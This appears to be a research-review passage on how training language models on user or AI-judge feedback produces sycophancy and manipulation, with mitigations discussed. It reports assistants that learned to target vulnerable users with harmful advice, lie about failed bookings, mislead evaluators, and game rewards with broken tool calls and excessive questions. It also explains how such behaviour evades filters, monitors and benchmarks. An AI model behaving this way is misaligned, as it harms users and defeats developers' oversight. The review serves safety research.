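An AI judge doesn't share the woman's hopes about her employer, and a developer can tell it in writing not to reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for methods that use feedback from AI systems or explicit rules, such as Constitutional AI. But an AI judge can still come to favor agreement, either from the human text and preferences in its training or from badly written instructions.

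Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested what AI judges reward when they follow written principles. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, including one for sycophancy. Three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, each ranked replies using the constitution and scored them on the criteria that varied most. The team used these rankings and scores to estimate how much weight each model effectively gave each criterion.

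All three models used the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy. But Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning its rankings rewarded it, while Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. The choice of model therefore matters, because written principles don't guarantee an impartial judge.

This method's advantage was that the developers could see the problem and correct it. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, then trained each model on the replies that scored highest under the corrected reward. To test the result, they asked the models to rate the same piece of writing after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to arguments, which the models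 hadn't trained on.

This supports in practice the kind of penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, although Gaebler and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths rather than calculating the smallest one that would work. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave a more sycophantic reply a lower sycophancy score. The team trained on replies chosen from a fixed set, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would learn to exploit those scoring errors with longer training.

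Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how a judge's instructions could cause sycophancy. They chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the guides encouraged it. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

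For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the two groups grew with optimisation, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3 after 1,000, as the theorem would suggest.

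The final effect was small, even though the team had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary-sounding instruction can make an AI judge reward agreement, but it can't show how often this happens in real training.

Neither study had people and AI judges compare the same replies, so their results can't show whether people or AI judges are less prone to reward agreement. AI judges do have a practical advantage, because a developer can delete the line about contentious corrections from their scoring guide much more easily than anyone can change what millions of users like.

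### What the model knows about the user

Contact with a person can increase flattery even without feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree with a doubtful claim, each in the voice of an invented person. They tested 14 models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else had little effect.

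No training took place in this experiment, so the profile alone made the difference. OpenAI likewise reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer who sees more flattery after launching a product can't assume that users' ratings caused it, because the model may instead be responding to having more information about them.

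The profile raised the rate of flattery by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The invented people expressed their views more clearly than most real users do, so these figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. But the range makes it hard to believe that training assistants to please people must produce a high rate of flattery.

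Models also responded to signs of what the user wanted to hear. On average, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from people who invited it. An assistant that can tell these users apart could correct each of them tactfully, but if its reward is their approval, it could instead learn which of them to flatter.

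## Whether live feedback teaches models to manipulate people

A manipulative assistant changes what someone thinks or does by lying to her, leaving things out or playing on a weakness, whereas a flattering one agrees with what she already thinks. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. The assistant that steered people towards formal letters would fit this definition if what it told them about managers was false.

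In theory, a model that learns from people's reactions has an incentive to manipulate them. But developers usually start from a model whose safety training discourages lying and harmful advice, so it wasn't obvious that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would lead to manipulation.

### An experiment with simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to imitate a live feedback loop. In each round, the users talked to the current assistant and rated its replies from 1 to 10. To imitate the sparse ratings a real product receives, the team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant on those examples and used the new version in the next round. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky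 optimisation (KTO), which suits such data because it needs only replies labelled good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same request.

The assistant was a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. The team tried four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | Encourage the habit, including theft, violence and drug use |
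| Booking travel or events | An apparently successful booking, since they couldn't see the booking tool fail | Claim the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation that followed a harmful choice, which always turned out pleasantly | Leave out the risks, so that more users made the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

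In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing. Before this training, the assistant had behaved well in nearly every case, except for some of the risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the team repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

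Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and a first attempt at gambling doesn't always go well. They were testing whether manipulation could emerge, not how often it would. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate without any live people if the feedback rewards it. It doesn't show how often real users give such feedback, and simulated users differ from real ones in many ways.

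### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Because most people wouldn't reward an assistant for encouraging them to steal, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mixed population. In this version, 98% of the simulated users rewarded good advice and 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The assistant could see a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the 2% described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

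An invented example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose honest replies earn an average approval of 0.7 from most users but only 0.3 from the vulnerable 2%, who give 0.9 to replies that validate whatever they want to do. The average approval is then

$$\text{Honest with everyone: } 0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.692$$

$$\text{Validating only the 2\%: } 0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.704$$

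Approval among the vulnerable users triples, but average approval across all users rises by only 0.012. If approval is the share of users who give a thumbs-up, a trial would need about 23,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A developer who detected it would probably take it for a small improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find two vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

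Training uses individual conversations, so it can respond to a difference that doesn't show in the average. It may even give vulnerable users extra weight. If they give the highest ratings, and the developer keeps only the highest-rated sixteenth of all conversations as good examples, then these 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples. The assistant can also earn higher approval by telling users apart. If it validated everyone, and the other 98% rated that 0.4, average approval would fall to 0.41.

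The assistant can learn to target vulnerable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In a further test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for the vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with descriptions of gullibility. It also targeted vulnerable users when it couldn't see their profiles and both kinds of user opened with identical messages. It used the rest of the conversation to guess which kind it was talking to, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

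The risk of manipulation is a reason to worry more about users' ratings than about annotators'. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that many annotators share. A user, however, reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she rates. Annotators who chat with the model and judge its replies as they go, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are in the same position as users.

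### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues were surprised by how little the obvious remedies helped. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every training round, up to 75% of the examples, but this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much in the therapy-style setting.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and discard any in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried giving this filter written principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political settings, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

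In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead learned to question whether users really wanted to go, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Users would discover a lie about a flight by the time they reached the airport, but those who decided to stay home might never learn that the booking tool was broken.

When the team let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes proposed deceiving her for her own benefit. It rarely stated harmful motives openly, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have to judge the plan itself and couldn't just look for bad intentions.

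### Wrong answers that people accept

The best-known experiment on real people's judgement used paid evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

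Wen and colleagues then had 35 readers and 10 programming students judge answers the models gave before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often afterwards. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer.

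| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' own tests despite containing errors. The students hadn't supplied the reward, so what the model had learned about passing simple tests carried over to people it had never encountered.

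A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training behind these results. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story down to its opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

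Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story training with general preferences, using a newer model and showing the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories as in the original but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or their other changes therefore account for part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either, though those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

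People in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after training, and nobody has overturned that finding. But the flaws in the training make the size of the effect weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell what is right, persuasiveness is most of what training can reward. The woman with the letter is in roughly this position when she rates advice about employment law. Carroll, who also co-led the experiment on simulated ratings, and the other reviewers don't dispute that training on users' feedback can lead to manipulation.

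### What real users reward

In a live test at Meta, users gave more heart reactions to an assistant that was more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI users. Users gave the 0.1 version 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version 28% more. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

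The third version used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the first. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

Saying goodbye too often is too crude to count as manipulation, but other results are more worrying. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only 28 more per 100,000 replies, so a small minority of users could account for it. Han and colleagues broke the results down by topic, but that breakdown can't show whether particular kinds of user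 were responsible.

No study has counted how many real users would reward a model for harming them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of moderate or severe vulnerability in about 31,000 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied, or roughly 2%. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis with little support, appeared in about one conversation in 300. A vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice, so these figures don't show how many users would. But given these figures, it seems reasonable for a developer to plan for a minority of 2%.

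People who have been misled may also give good ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes an experiment by Sabour and others in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that real users' ratings wouldn't reliably discourage such an adviser, but it doesn't show that training would produce one, because the researchers gave the model its goal.

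Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This evidence is only suggestive, because those platforms also offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable users.

### Cursor's live loop

Cursor's March 2026 description of how it trains Composer is the most detailed public account of a live feedback loop. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens of customers' interactions. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress.

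In a live comparison, the method raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in customers' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Live training is only part of how Cursor develops these models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on many coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions.

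Composer learned at least two ways to game the live reward. One involved tool calls, the requests it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, trying scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

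Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because Cursor wanted Composer to keep asking useful questions. But the reward never favoured editing over asking, however clear the request was, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward until editing stabilised.

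Both tricks exploited how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a reward, which is not much like manipulating a person. Similar gaming can happen without live users. Cursor reports that large-scale training on artificial tasks also led to unexpected gaming in a later model, Composer 2.5. Cursor's live training is therefore good evidence that a model will find gaps in a reward based on users' behaviour, but weak evidence that it will learn to deceive users.

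### Why Cursor noticed

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas customers who are trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But that condition is very doubtful, since both tricks exploited something the reward had left out.

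In their own example, customers also contributed less than the argument claims. Cursor caught Composer asking too many questions by tracking how often the model edited code. Customers' reactions were already part of the reward, which had encouraged the questions. Cursor needed a second measure that the training wasn't trying to raise. Coding provides many, such as whether a program runs or a test passes, and customers react quickly.

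Advice is much harder to check, because the woman may wait weeks for her boss's answer and the developer will probably never see it. The developer could still track something like Cursor's editing rate, such as the share of mistaken claims that the assistant corrects. If that share fell from one version to the next while approval rose, the developer would have reason to investigate. But to measure it, a person or another model would have to know which claims were mistaken.

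Companionship may have no outcome apart from how the conversation feels. A companion that makes someone more dependent on it may get better ratings and more use, both of which its developer is likely to watch. The developer can't count on users to complain, either. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting people's beliefs, users often sought validation and built on what they were told, but rarely tested it against reality. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. In about 50 cases where people had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, most people still held it and expressed no regret.

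### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can try to avoid rewarding a model for false hope by asking people to rate it after they know what happened. Liang and colleagues did this with simulated outcomes for their shopping chatbot. The Llama model that acted as judge also played the shopper and predicted how each purchase would turn out. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course.

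When simulated shoppers rated a chatbot before seeing how their purchases turned out, their ratings rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. Training on shopping with later ratings also made chatbots invent fewer facts in a general test, raising their average score from 0.44 to 0.50. After training on immediate ratings, the average was 0.43.

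The benefit carried over to real shoppers, who regretted their decisions much less often with the chatbot trained on later verdicts. People's immediate ratings of that chatbot were significantly correlated with how well they had actually done, but their ratings of the one trained on immediate verdicts were not. Training on immediate approval had apparently made it an unreliable measure of that chatbot's quality.

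Simulating the outcome has an advantage over waiting for it, because every judge gets to see one. Suppose that, in the 2% example, vulnerable users who learn the consequences before rating give 0.2 to validation and 0.6 to honesty. If a share *s* of them find out in time, their average approval is

$$\text{Validation: } 0.9 - 0.7s \qquad\qquad \text{Honesty: } 0.3 + 0.3s$$

Honesty is rewarded more than validation only when *s*, the share of users who learn the outcome before rating, is above 0.6. If half of them learned it by then, the assistant would still gain by validating them. When users see a simulated outcome before rating, *s* is 1, so honesty is rewarded more.

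However, the simulation has to predict outcomes well enough, because a wrong prediction can teach the chatbot to give bad advice even if the chatbot can't influence that prediction. If the simulator wrongly predicts that bosses give in to insistent letters, the chatbot will learn to write such letters. Predicting a boss's reaction is much harder than checking a television's resolution, and Liang and colleagues say that longer and more complicated situations will need more adaptive simulations.

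Some harms also produce no outcome that can be shown to the person giving feedback. In the study with people, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a suitable item. Users would be unable to penalise the booking assistant that raised doubts about the weather for the same reason.

### Delayed batches and release checks

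Storing users' ratings for a month and then training on them is a different safeguard, because it delays the training while users still give their ratings just as early. The delay helps if the developer uses it to collect later evidence, such as a complaint or a returned purchase, and to look for groups of users whose ratings have changed. A five-hour training cycle leaves little time for this.

Delay also has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues keep their cycle short so that the model learns from replies that it, or a nearly identical version, has just written. They expect older data to make training harder and over-optimisation more likely. Slower cycles also help against manipulation only if someone checks the model between rounds. Williams and colleagues' assistant became harmful within a few rounds, which would take about a day at Cursor's pace and a few months with monthly batches.

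The problems a release check can catch depend on what it measures. Cursor tests each new Composer on a set of coding tasks and releases it only if its performance has not declined significantly, which is a sensible way to catch worse code. Han and colleagues propose using their predictor of hearts as a release check, because its scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier models. But the version that kept saying goodbye would score better on this check, just as a trial based on approval failed to stop OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

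General safety tests can also miss harmful behaviour aimed at only some users. Williams and colleagues tested their trained assistants on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed from before training. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the assistant's scores didn't change at all. Adding safety data during training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

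A more suitable test would send the assistant the same message with different user profiles and compare the replies. This would have caught the assistant that encouraged gullible users, but might have missed the one that targeted people who liked red, since a tester would have to think of varying users' colour preferences. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to attempt manipulation didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting attempts may be a poor measure of harm.

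Developers can also use the feedback to choose which conversations to review. In the 2% example, a random sample of conversations contains few vulnerable users, but the highest-rated conversations may contain many, so reviewers should read those first. They could look for users whose approval has risen sharply since the last version, and ask someone other than the user whether the advice was good. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. Outside testers usually can't do this because they don't have those conversations.
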